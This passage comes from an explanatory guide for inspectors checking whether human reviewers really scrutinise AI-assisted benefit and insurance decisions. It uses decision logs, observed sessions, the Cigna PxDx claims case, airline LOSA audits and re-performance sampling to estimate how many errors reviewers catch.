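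Reviewers who are honest and unafraid can still overrate their own checking. They know about the errors they caught but not the ones they missed, so a reviewer who misses most errors may believe they catch nearly all of them. Scepticism about the system doesn't show that a reviewer checks it well either, since the Polish counsellors criticised the algorithm and still left almost all its proposals unchanged. The Dutch authority cites a British study in which London police officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition three times more often than was justified. This is only indirect evidence about self-assessment, because the officers were judging the technology and not their own checks.

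An inspector can partly test reviewers' self-knowledge by asking them to estimate their average time per case and the number of proposals they rejected last month. The inspector asks before showing any figures because, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains, people tend to latch on to the first information they see. If a reviewer estimates ten minutes per case, the log shows fifty seconds, and the reviewer cannot explain the gap, their other estimates deserve little weight. A close match shows that reviewers know their own pace, but it doesn't show what share of the system's errors they catch.

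## What can decision logs show?

A decision log can cover every case, while an inspector can interview only some reviewers and watch them for only a few hours.

Suppose a fourth benefits office, larger than the three described earlier, uses an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each application. The system makes 20,000 recommendations a month, and a reviewer must accept or override each one. The office pays for 520 hours of review a month, or about 94 seconds a case. In the log, however, the median time between opening a case and deciding it is 11 seconds.

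When a log shows cases decided in seconds, reviewers may be clicking through the queue and spending the rest of their paid hours on something else, or they may be settling easy cases quickly to save time for hard ones. An inspector can tell which only if the log records enough about each case.

### What the log should record

Many organisations can show that a reviewer overrode a recommendation, but far fewer can show what the reviewer knew at the time, according to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion site. In Phiri's example, a clinician overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what was on the clinician's screen, which version of the model was running, or whether the clinician could still have intervened. Royce Priem adds in a reply that some of these facts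 exist only at the moment of decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later if the system didn't record them. These are practitioners' opinions, not research or the Commission's position, but their practical point is sound.

| Field | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|
| Case number, and the system and version that produced the output | Whether the AI handled this case, and whether reviewers' behaviour changed after an update |
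| The recommendation and any confidence score | Whether reviewers look harder at uncertain cases |
| What the reviewer saw, including each document opened | Whether the reviewer had the facts needed to notice an error |
| The reviewer's personal login | Who decided, and how reviewers compare |
| Times at which the reviewer opened and decided the case, and at which the decision took effect | How long the review took, and whether it came early enough to matter |
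| The action: accept, change, reject or refer to a colleague | The override rate |
| The reason, and whether the reviewer typed it, picked it from a menu or left a draft unchanged | Whether the reason relates to this case |
| Later views and edits, with the old and new text | Whether someone improved the record afterwards |

The version matters partly because a change in a system's logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete, as the EDPS warns in its checklist. The system's name matters in disputes. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some US health insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' insurance claims, and that this can be difficult to disprove.

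### Getting the log from the system

A deployer will usually offer a spreadsheet. Even if its staff prepared it honestly, someone chose the rows and columns. The spreadsheet may leave out cases that reviewers handled in bulk, give dates without times, or show only the latest wording of a reason that someone has edited. The inspector should get the data from the system itself:

1. Ask which systems record reviewers' work. The document store and the login server often keep separate records from the decision software.
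2. Watch an administrator run the query, and keep both the text of the query and the unedited output.
3. Compare the number of cases with a total from elsewhere, such as decision letters sent, and look for gaps in the case numbers.
4. Have a reviewer handle one test case while the inspector notes the times on a separate clock, then find that case in the log.

The last step shows when the timer starts and whether the log records that a reviewer opened a document. Without it, the inspector could mistake a quirk of the software for carelessness by the reviewer.

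### Cigna's PxDx reviews

Journalists used this kind of data to investigate Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Citing internal documents, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, March 2023) reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

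Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that care necessary. Cigna pays if the codes match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a company doctor who can sign the denial. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials.

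One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would have been poor evidence that the denials were right.

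Cigna told the journalists that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said PxDx was software, but not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* states that Cigna used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them, and automatically paid 94% of the claims. According to Cigna, PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all claims, doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. Cigna also said that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match.

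Most of this reply concerns the scale and purpose of PxDx, not the quality of the doctors' reviews. The 94% is the share of claims that the software passed without a doctor, so it doesn't show what doctors did with the rest.

Regulators and politicians asked for more detailed data. ProPublica reported that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked how many PxDx denials each medical director had made and how often patients appealed and won. Its chair noted that patients in Cigna's plans under Medicare Advantage, a public programme run through private insurers, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That success rate isn't an error rate for PxDx, because advance authorisation is a different type of review and people probably appeal the refusals they have the best chance of overturning.

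Cigna members in California sued in 2023, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. At this stage a judge considers only whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if true. The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge held that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dropped three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims.

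In its formal answer in May 2025, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx on some claims from two of the plaintiffs but again denied that PxDx was an algorithm. Later that month, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

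The California court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. It had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, and the two sides asked it to let the plaintiffs request class-action status by 29 October 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by 24 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar class action in Connecticut shares much of the evidence, and a third plaintiff, also from Connecticut, withdrew her suit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

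PxDx matches codes by fixed rules, so the case offers little evidence about how people respond to a system that learns from data. The tests of speed and volume apply better to such systems, because they measure the reviewers' work rather than the software. Even by Cigna's own description, a doctor who only confirmed that two codes didn't match would be repeating the software's check. Van Terheyden won his appeal after someone consulted his medical record.

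### Time per case

In the 20,000-case office, the median alone could mislead an inspector. If reviewers spent 11 seconds on 90% of cases and 14 minutes on the rest, the average would be about 94 seconds and they would be using all their paid time. The inspector can check this by adding up the logged times. If the total is close to the 520 paid hours, reviewers are concentrating on some cases, and the inspector needs to find out whether those are the right ones. If nearly every case takes about 11 seconds, the total is about 61 hours, and someone has to explain how reviewers spent the other 459 paid hours.

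Review time should also rise with the length of the file. A reviewer may be able to read a two-page form in 11 seconds, but not a 40-page file. Short times can have innocent explanations. A colleague may have summarised the case beforehand, the reviewer may have read the file in another program, or the timer may start only when the reviewer opens the final screen. The inspector can confirm or rule out most of these using access records and their own test case. Long times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

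Times can also settle disputes about incentives. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes another type of review at the company, in which nurses prepared cases and doctors decided them. Debby Day, a former medical director, said that denying was fastest because a doctor could paste in the nurse's wording. Cigna replied that approving would be far quicker, since a denial required a letter and a deeper look at the clinical data. A log that records each decision and when the case was opened and closed would show which was faster.

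### Batches and workloads

A batch appears in the log as a group of decisions with the same time stamp or only a second or two apart. This may be harmless. Some reviewers read cases one at a time and submit them together, and some software uploads decisions overnight. A single fact can also settle many cases, for example if the system has applied last year's benefit rate to all of them. The inspector should check whether the reviewer opened each file before submitting the batch. If not, the deployer needs to show where else the reviewer could have read the files.

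Inspectors can compare a reviewer's number of decisions with the hours they worked, even if the log doesn't record how long each case took. According to the Cigna documents, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months of full-time work is roughly 340 hours, or about ten seconds per claim if the doctor did nothing else. This calculation doesn't rely on the 1.2-second average, which Cigna disputes, but it does assume that the count is right and that one person made all those decisions.

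Reviewers' working hours should come from payroll or rotas, because the decision log may not record when a reviewer was in training or on leave. An impossible workload can have an ordinary cause, such as unrecorded overtime or several people working under one login. Shared logins are still a fault, because nobody can tell from the log who reviewed a case.

Rucker and Armstrong applied a version of this test to the monthly dashboard on which Cigna compared more than 70 doctors. The dashboard listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to authorise treatment in advance. They multiplied each doctor's cases by the handle times and divided the total by the hours worked. On this formula, a doctor who decided 1,800 four-minute cases in 100 hours would score 120%. The results matched the dashboard's score exactly for 87% of the doctors and were within one or two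 percentage points for all but one of the rest, which suggests that the score measured speed.

Cigna said it was wrong to call the figure a productivity score. It also said that the journalists' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that calculations based on it might be too, but did not say what was inaccurate. An inspector can leave much less room for this kind of dispute by taking the data directly from the system and keeping the query.

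The most careful reviewer can have a low score. Day scored below most of her colleagues, and her managers put her on an improvement plan that required her to reach at least 70%. She said she was slow because she was correcting errors in the files, such as a nurse's recommendation to deny an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. She also said she had asked how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. Inspectors should still interview the slowest reviewers as well as the fastest, and ask whether managers track errors as closely as speed.

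### Repeated reasons and late changes

An inspector can sort the reasons in a log by their exact wording and count the repeats. Hundreds of identical reasons may mean that reviewers paste in text without considering the case, as Day said some of her colleagues did with the nurses' wording. Cigna said that it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. Repetition can also be legitimate, because lawyers may have approved a standard sentence for refusal letters, and many applicants fail for the same reason, such as income above the limit.

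A better test is for the inspector to take 30 cases with the same wording and check whether each file supports the stated reason. If the reason is "income above the limit" and several of the files contain no income figures, nobody can have checked those cases properly. Varied wording doesn't prove review either, especially if the AI system drafts the reasons. The inspector then needs to know what the reviewer changed in the draft.

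Activity after a decision can reveal more if the system keeps an audit trail, a protected record of who created, changed or deleted data, and when. Drug inspectors routinely examine such records. If the logs show that a reviewer first opened the payslips an hour after refusing the claim, the reviewer did not use them to decide it. Edits also deserve attention if they cluster in the days after the inspector announced a visit, especially if they add reasons to old decisions.

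Staff also open old files for legitimate reasons, such as answering an appeal, writing a letter or correcting a spelling mistake. Two systems' clocks may differ, so a document opened just before the decision can appear to have been opened after it. The inspector can use the test case to measure that difference, then check who made each change, what the text was before, and whether the deployer marked the addition as later.

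### Override rates by reviewer and outcome

In the 20,000-case office, reviewers override 0.6% of recommendations, or 120 a month. An overall rate can hide large differences between reviewers. If the office assigns cases at random, a reviewer who handles 5,000 of them should override about 30, and the number would usually fall between 19 and 41 by chance alone. A reviewer who overrides none is behaving differently from the rest. If the office doesn't assign cases at random, the difference may come from the cases each reviewer gets. A specialist in self-employed applicants may see more of the system's errors, while a new recruit may get only simple renewals.

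The inspector should also separate the overrides by outcome. If all 120 changed a refusal into a payment, reviewers may be correcting a system that is too strict, or they may be checking only refusals and letting wrongful payments through. If all 120 changed a payment into a refusal, the review is not helping applicants whom the system wrongly refused. An uneven split is reasonable if the system makes one kind of error more often than the other.

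Changes over time are similarly ambiguous. A falling override rate after an update may mean that the new version makes fewer mistakes, or that reviewers have learned to trust it. The inspector can use the version numbers in the log to see when the system was updated, but needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### From the override rate to the detection rate

The override rate is low in the 20,000-case office, but that would be fine if the system were almost always right. To interpret the rate, the inspector needs three other quantities:

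- *e*, the AI system's error rate, meaning the share of its recommendations that are wrong;
- *d*, the detection rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and override;
- *f*, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override by mistake.

Every override falls on either a wrong recommendation or a correct one. Overrides of wrong recommendations make up *e* × *d* of all cases. Correct recommendations make up 1 − *e* of all cases, and reviewers override a share *f* of them. Adding the two gives:

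override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Solving for the detection rate gives:

*d* = (override rate − (1 − *e*)·*f*) / *e*

Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers mistakenly override 0.2% of the correct ones. Then *d* = (0.6% − 95% × 0.2%) / 5%, or about 8%. Each month, the system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations and 19,000 correct ones. Reviewers override 38 of the correct ones, so their other 82 overrides, out of 120, catch errors. The remaining 918 errors get through.

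The result depends heavily on the error rate and much less on *f*. Even if reviewers never overrode a correct recommendation, the 120 overrides would catch only 12% of the errors. But if only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same override rate would imply a detection rate of about 40%, and if 10% were wrong, about 4%. The log doesn't contain the error rate, so the inspector has to estimate it by re-performance or other means. A deployer who defends a low override rate by saying that the system is accurate should therefore have to show how it measured accuracy.

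A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose a reviewer overrides 5% of cases at random, without reading them. The AI system is also wrong 5% of the time, so the rate looks about right. But this reviewer overrides wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so *d* and *f* are both 5%. The table compares the random reviewer with the existing staff and with a skilled reviewer who also overrides 5% of cases. It assumes that each handles all 20,000 cases and that overriding a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision.

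| | Existing staff | Random reviewer | Skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught, out of 1,000 | 82 | 50 | 800 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, out of 19,000 | 38 | 950 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 956 | 1,900 | 400 |

The random reviewer nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, from 1,000 to 1,900. The existing staff reduce it only slightly, from 1,000 to 956. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. With an error rate of 5%, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Inspectors can't tell whether reviewers meet this threshold from a count of overrides, because the random reviewer and the skilled one both override 1,000 cases.

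## What does watching reviewers at work show?

In an observed session, the inspector watches a reviewer handle real or test cases and notes what they do. The inspector could soon tell a skilled reviewer from one who decides at random, even if both have the same override rate, because only the skilled one reads the files. The main weakness of this method is that people work differently when someone is watching.

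### Running an observed session

As with interviews, the inspector should choose reviewers from the decision log rather than let a manager choose them. The log also shows when the queue is longest and who usually works then. A good set of sessions includes a busy hour, the end of a shift, and reviewers with high and low override rates. Reviewers should take cases in the order the system presents them, so that nobody can select cases that make the review look good.

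For the first half hour or so, the inspector sits where they can see the reviewer's screen and says nothing. For each case, they write down when the reviewer opened it, which screens and documents the reviewer looked at and in what order, when the reviewer decided, and any interruptions.

The inspector then asks the reviewer to think aloud. A caseworker might say, "The rent looks too low for that street, so I'm checking the tenancy agreement." Another might read out the system's score and click "accept". Thinking aloud shows what the reviewer is looking for and whether they form a view before they see the recommendation. It also slows them down, so the inspector should keep these timings separate from those recorded while the reviewer worked in silence.

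Finally, the reviewer moves to a test environment, overrules a recommendation and stops the system. The inspector counts the clicks and seconds it takes to overrule the recommendation, then checks whether the refusal letter has been removed from the outgoing post. For the stop function, they note how long the system keeps issuing decisions after the reviewer presses the button, and who can restart it. The test version should match the live one, and the reviewer should use a copy of their own account, because an administrator's account may have permissions that caseworkers lack.

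### What only an observer sees

In the 20,000-case office, accepting a recommendation might take one click, while overriding it takes nine clicks on three screens and a typed explanation. If an override takes two minutes, it takes longer than the 94 seconds of paid reviewer time available for a whole case. An observer may see a reviewer start an override, look at the length of the queue, then go back and accept, which the log would record as an ordinary acceptance.

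Even a log that lists every document a reviewer opens can't show whether they read it. An observer can see someone open a payslip and close it at once, or never scroll past the first page. An observer can also see careful work that leaves no record, such as a caseworker keeping a handwritten list of the system's known faults or asking a colleague across the desk about an unfamiliar type of contract.

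Observers also notice mistakes that the people making them miss and so could not report in an interview. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on assessing the teamwork and decision-making of flight crews, summarises a study by Thomas in which trained observers recorded 508 errors on 323 normal airline flights. The crews failed to notice almost half of them.

### How airlines observe pilots

In 1994, Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots applied their teamwork training on ordinary flights. It already had line checks, in which an examiner assesses a crew in flight, but many managers thought these gave little information about teamwork. With researchers from the University of Texas, Delta developed what became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and records problems and how the crew handles them. According to *Line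 Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), the developers worried most about whether pilots would behave normally in front of an observer, because pilots who felt threatened might "fake good performance".

The method therefore includes several promises to pilots, set out in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006). Management and the pilots' association jointly promise that observations will be confidential and will not lead to discipline. Observers record no names, flight numbers or dates. A crew can refuse an observer, who then finds another flight without asking why. After more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over an observation. They advise suspending the audit if many crews refuse, since this suggests that pilots don't trust it.

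Most observers are pilots from the same airline, but the FAA suggests drawing 10% to 20% from elsewhere, because staff stop noticing familiar problems. Observers train for two or three days, practise on scripted scenarios, and discuss their first one or two flights with a trainer. They make only brief notes in the cockpit, then write an account of the flight afterwards and classify each event with standard codes. An analyst checks the codes against the account, and a panel of airline staff then deletes any recorded error that broke no written procedure.

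The codes fall into three groups. The FAA says other high-risk jobs can use the same framework if experts in the job define their own categories. The categories for the benefits offices might look as follows.

| Category | Example from a cockpit | Possible example from a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: a difficulty the person did not cause | A thunderstorm, or a mistake by ground staff | The system's summary leaves out a payslip |
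| Error: an action or omission that departs from what the person or organisation intended | The crew skips a checklist item | The caseworker accepts a refusal without opening the file |
| Undesired state: a resulting situation with less margin for safety | The aircraft approaches the runway too fast | A wrong refusal is in the outgoing post |

Recording threats separately from errors helps an inspector avoid blaming caseworkers for faults in their tools. An inspector can also use the frequency of an error to help identify its cause. In the FAA's example, if 5% of crews miss a required announcement, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% miss it, the procedure is probably at fault. Similarly, if half the reviewers never open the payslips, an inspector should first check where the software puts them.

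### Does the aviation method give a true picture?

Pilots break rules even in front of LOSA observers. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. On 49% of flights, the observer recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory. Some crews discussed breaking a rule while the observer sat behind them.

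Other data provide a rough check on whether crews behaved normally while being observed. In Werfelman's figures, 4% of observed flights had an unstable approach, for example because the aircraft was too fast or descending too steeply. Crews broke off the landing in only 3% of those cases. *The Rare Go-Around* (Donoghue, 2012) cites studies by Airbus and the FAA in which 3% to 4% of all approaches were unstable and crews abandoned 2% to 3% of those. An anxious crew could easily have abandoned more landings to impress an observer, so the similarity suggests that pilots behaved fairly normally. However, the studies may have covered different airlines and defined an unstable approach differently.

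Joseph and Moulin (2005) were more sceptical in *State of the Art LOSA*, a review for France's civil aviation authority. They objected that people who published results never questioned whether the results were valid. For instance, observers recorded few errors while aircraft taxied to the gate, but they may have been tired by then. The errors that observers record most often may also be the easiest to see rather than the most common. Joseph and Moulin found little detail on how observers learned to apply the codes consistently.

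Joseph and Moulin's main objection is that nobody can reliably tell a deliberate shortcut from a slip without talking to the crew afterwards. LOSA observers do not do this, because pilots might then feel they were being assessed. James Klinect, one of LOSA's developers, accepted that observers cannot read pilots' minds, but explains in Werfelman's article that they infer intent from signs such as a crew missing the same call four or five times. An inspector of AI oversight can avoid much of this problem by watching in silence first and asking about particular cases later.

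Air traffic control has adapted the method, and its version is closer to AI oversight because controllers, like AI reviewers, work at screens. *Normal operations safety survey*, a dissertation on the adaptation, describes how trained staff watch over controllers' shoulders to see how daily work has drifted from the intended procedure.

The promises made to pilots are harder to transfer. An airline commissions LOSA to learn about itself, while a regulator's visit may end in a fine, so managers have a reason to coach their staff. An inspector can't promise the deployer that the visit will have no consequences. If the law allows it, they may be able to promise not to name reviewers in the finding or give their managers notes on individuals. Even so, reviewers will probably behave less naturally than pilots do under LOSA.

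### How much does being watched change behaviour?

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing they are being observed. Hospitals are a good place to measure it because auditors check whether staff clean their hands, and electronic dispensers can count how often staff do so when no auditor is there.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used a location system to track auditors and record every use of soap and hand rub in two units of a teaching hospital for eight months. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The visible dispensers had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in the previous week and 1.50 in the one to five minutes before an auditor arrived, so staff changed their behaviour only once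 they could see the auditor.

The study covered only one hospital and found no significant change inside patient rooms. It also counted how often staff cleaned their hands, without showing whether they did so at the right moments.

A German study from October 2026, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), estimated the effect of observation on compliance itself. A trained student observed an intensive care unit in ten sessions over about five weeks, and staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. Using dispenser counts from other days, the researchers estimated a normal rate of about 53% by reducing the observed rate by 24%. The normal rate may have been lower still, because the averages they report, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without, imply a reduction of a third and a normal rate of about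 47%.

Hand cleaning in the German unit returned to its earlier level as soon as the student left. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80% to 85% there over the years. Rahe and colleagues take this as a sign that a more senior observer distorts behaviour more. The evidence is weak because the specialist visited at other times, but it is a reason to send a junior inspector to sit beside reviewers.

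No standard correction exists because the effect varies too much. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites studies that compared open with covert observation and found gaps of 7 to 34 percentage points. Covert observation is hard to keep secret. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff described nurses warning colleagues that auditors had arrived. Caseworkers in an open-plan office could message each other the same warning.

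Being watched may also change results. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined the Joint Commission's accreditation visits to 1,984 US hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared about 245,000 admissions of patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

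Thirty-day mortality was 7.03% for patients admitted during inspection weeks and 7.21% for those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death in 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. The researchers also randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced.

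The cause is less clear. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the infection and safety measures they examined. According to Miller's Harvard Medical School news article, *Under Scrutiny*, they thought greater general vigilance might explain the result, but they had no direct measure of it. The effect is also small, and the confidence interval nearly includes zero. Still, these inspections were unannounced, as many drug inspections are. Surprise limits what an organisation can prepare, but staff can still take more care once the inspectors arrive.

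### Comparing the observed pace with capacity

Inspectors can use this distortion as evidence. In the office with 20,000 cases a month, reviewers take an average of six minutes a case while the inspector watches. At that pace, the full caseload would take 2,000 hours a month, but the office pays for only 520, so reviewers cannot normally spend six minutes on every case.

The office might reply that thinking aloud slowed its reviewers. The inspector can check this against the silent part of the session. Even if talking took up half of the six minutes, the caseload would still need 1,000 hours. Unrecorded overtime is a less plausible explanation, because the missing 1,480 hours would take about nine more full-time employees.

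A better defence is that reviewers normally spend six minutes on difficult cases and a few seconds on easy ones. If the easy cases take 11 seconds each, the office has time to spend six minutes on about 24% of its cases. The more cases the inspector watches, the less likely it is that they all happened to be difficult. If reviewers spent about six minutes on each of ten cases from a randomly ordered queue, the chance of drawing all ten from that 24% is less than one in a million.

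The log can then serve the same purpose as the hospital's dispensers. The inspector extracts it again a week after the visit and compares each observed reviewer's review times before, during and after the session. If a reviewer's median was 11 seconds the week before, six minutes during the session and 12 seconds the next day, the visit almost certainly caused the change. The inspector can compare override rates in the same way, although a few sessions will contain too few overrides to support a firm conclusion.

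A large gap also helps identify the remedy. Rahe and colleagues concluded that hospital staff who cleaned their hands properly under observation knew what to do, so more training was unlikely to help. Reviewers who open the payslips and check the figures when someone is watching probably don't need more training either. The office needs more review hours or fewer cases, or it must accept that most decisions get no real review.

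Poor work in front of an inspector is stronger evidence of how a reviewer usually works than good work is. A reviewer who accepts refusals without opening the files while an inspector sits beside them is unlikely to be more careful alone. Nerves could explain a fumbled override or a forgotten step, but they probably wouldn't explain leaving the files unopened for a whole session.

Observed sessions are too short to measure the detection rate. At six minutes a case, a reviewer completes about 20 cases in two hours. If 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong, a two-hour session will contain one wrong recommendation on average, and the inspector may not recognise it. Watching reviewers deal with 50 wrong recommendations would take about 100 hours.

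## What do re-performance and planted errors establish?

To measure a detection rate, an inspector needs many AI outputs that are known to be wrong. In re-performance, experts look for them in past cases. These are errors the system really made, but a sample may contain only a few. The inspector can instead plant as many errors as the test needs in the reviewers' queue, but has to invent them.

### Deciding past cases again

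In the 20,000-case benefits office, re-performance could go like this:

1. The inspector draws 300 cases at random from the full log for one month. Most will be cases in which the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and any missed errors are among those. A sample of overrides alone would contain none.
2. Someone who will not decide the cases removes the system's recommendation, score and summary, the reviewer's decision and notes, and anything that arrived later, such as an appeal.
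3. Two benefits experts decide every case separately. They get the whole file, including any documents that the office's reviewers could not open.
4. If the experts disagree, they discuss the case, and a third expert decides it if they still cannot agree. The inspector writes this rule down beforehand and keeps the experts' first answers.
5. The inspector then reveals what the system recommended and what the reviewer did, and counts the results.
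6. The deployer may comment on each disputed case and produce documents that the experts lacked.

The Houston Forensic Science Center uses a similar procedure for some firearms examinations. A second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions when checking the work, but in a "blind verification" the laboratory hides them. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the two examiners at first reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind verifications, and settled all eight by discussion. Trained examiners can differ that often on the same evidence, so an inspector shouldn't treat one expert's opinion as the right answer.

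Suppose the experts find that the AI system was wrong in 15 of the 300 cases, and that reviewers caught one of these errors.

| | Reviewer agreed with the AI | Reviewer overrode the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 285 | 0 | 285 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 299 | 1 | 300 |

The bottom row of results gives the detection rate, 1 in 15 or about 7%. The row above it shows how many correct recommendations reviewers wrongly overrode, which was none in this sample. Where there are more than two possible outcomes, such as different benefit amounts, the inspector should also check that an override led to the right result, because a reviewer can replace one wrong amount with another.

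For each of the 14 missed errors, the inspector then asks whether the reviewer could have seen the evidence the experts relied on. If the reviewer could have opened it with one click, the office has to explain why nobody did.

### How many cases are enough?

Auditors often start with a sample in which they hope to find no failures. If 5% of all cases were failures, each randomly chosen case would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that 59 were all sound would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An inspector who finds no failures in 59 randomly chosen cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1%.

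The same calculation gives 29 cases to support a failure rate below 10% and 299 for a rate below 1%. If the inspector finds one failure, the number of cases needed to support a rate below 5% rises to 93.

The deployer and the inspector must agree on what counts as a failure, because a sample of 59 cases is easy to misuse. If the final decision was right in 59 randomly chosen cases, that supports the claim that fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong. But a system that is right 98% of the time could easily produce that result without any reviewers. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of the *errors*, the deployer would need 59 wrong recommendations, all of them caught. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, it would have to re-decide about 1,180 cases to find that many.

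Small samples can expose poor oversight. If reviewers caught half of all errors, they would catch one or none out of 15 only about once in 2,000 samples. The exact 95% interval, the range of true detection rates compatible with the count at that confidence level, runs from 0.2% to 32%. The re-performance therefore rules out a detection rate of 40% or higher, but not one of 30%.

The log narrows the range. Reviewers overrode 120 recommendations that month, so they caught at most 120 errors. The sample had 15 wrong recommendations in 300, which gives an interval of about 2.8% to 8.1% for the system's error rate. Even at 2.8%, the system would have made 560 wrong recommendations in the month, and reviewers would have caught at most about 21% of them. This ceiling doesn't depend on the single error that reviewers caught in the sample, so one more catch would hardly matter.

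Inspectors can also use the sample to estimate how many people were affected. After review, 14 of the 300 decisions were still wrong, which suggests about 930 wrong decisions for the whole month, with a range of roughly 500 to 1,500.

Expert time limits the size of the sample. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on every case, re-deciding 300 cases takes 200 hours. At the EDPS's example rate of 10%, the office would sample 2,000 cases a month. Re-deciding all of them would take over 1,300 hours, more than double the 520 hours the office pays for review. Samples of that size suit a quicker check, such as whether the stated reason matches the file.

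### Cases with no agreed right answer

Sometimes experts still disagree after discussion because the rules leave room for judgment. The third expert's vote then decides how the case is counted, but doesn't show that the other view was wrong. Marking such cases as contestable and calculating the result both ways is more honest.

Suppose 12 of the 285 recommendations that counted as right were contestable, and reviewers had accepted all 12. Reviewers caught 1 of 15 errors if the system was right on all 12, and 1 of 27 if it was wrong on all 12. The detection rate is between 4% and 7%, so the finding holds either way. The system's error rate is much less certain, ranging from 5% to 9%.

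Almost every case is contestable for some decisions, such as whether a claimant made "reasonable efforts" to find work or which applicants seem most promising. The inspector can then measure how often people agree instead of who is right. Suppose two experts who decide separately agree with each other in 85% of cases, and each agrees with the AI system in about 85%. Reviewers who judged for themselves as the experts do would contradict the system in about 45 of 300 cases. If they contradicted it only once, then whoever was right, they were almost certainly not forming their own view.

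The office may have told reviewers to override only clear mistakes and let any defensible recommendation stand, which would produce high agreement with the AI even among careful reviewers. The inspector should ask for that instruction in writing, then plant a few recommendations that no expert would defend.

### What a second look found in New York

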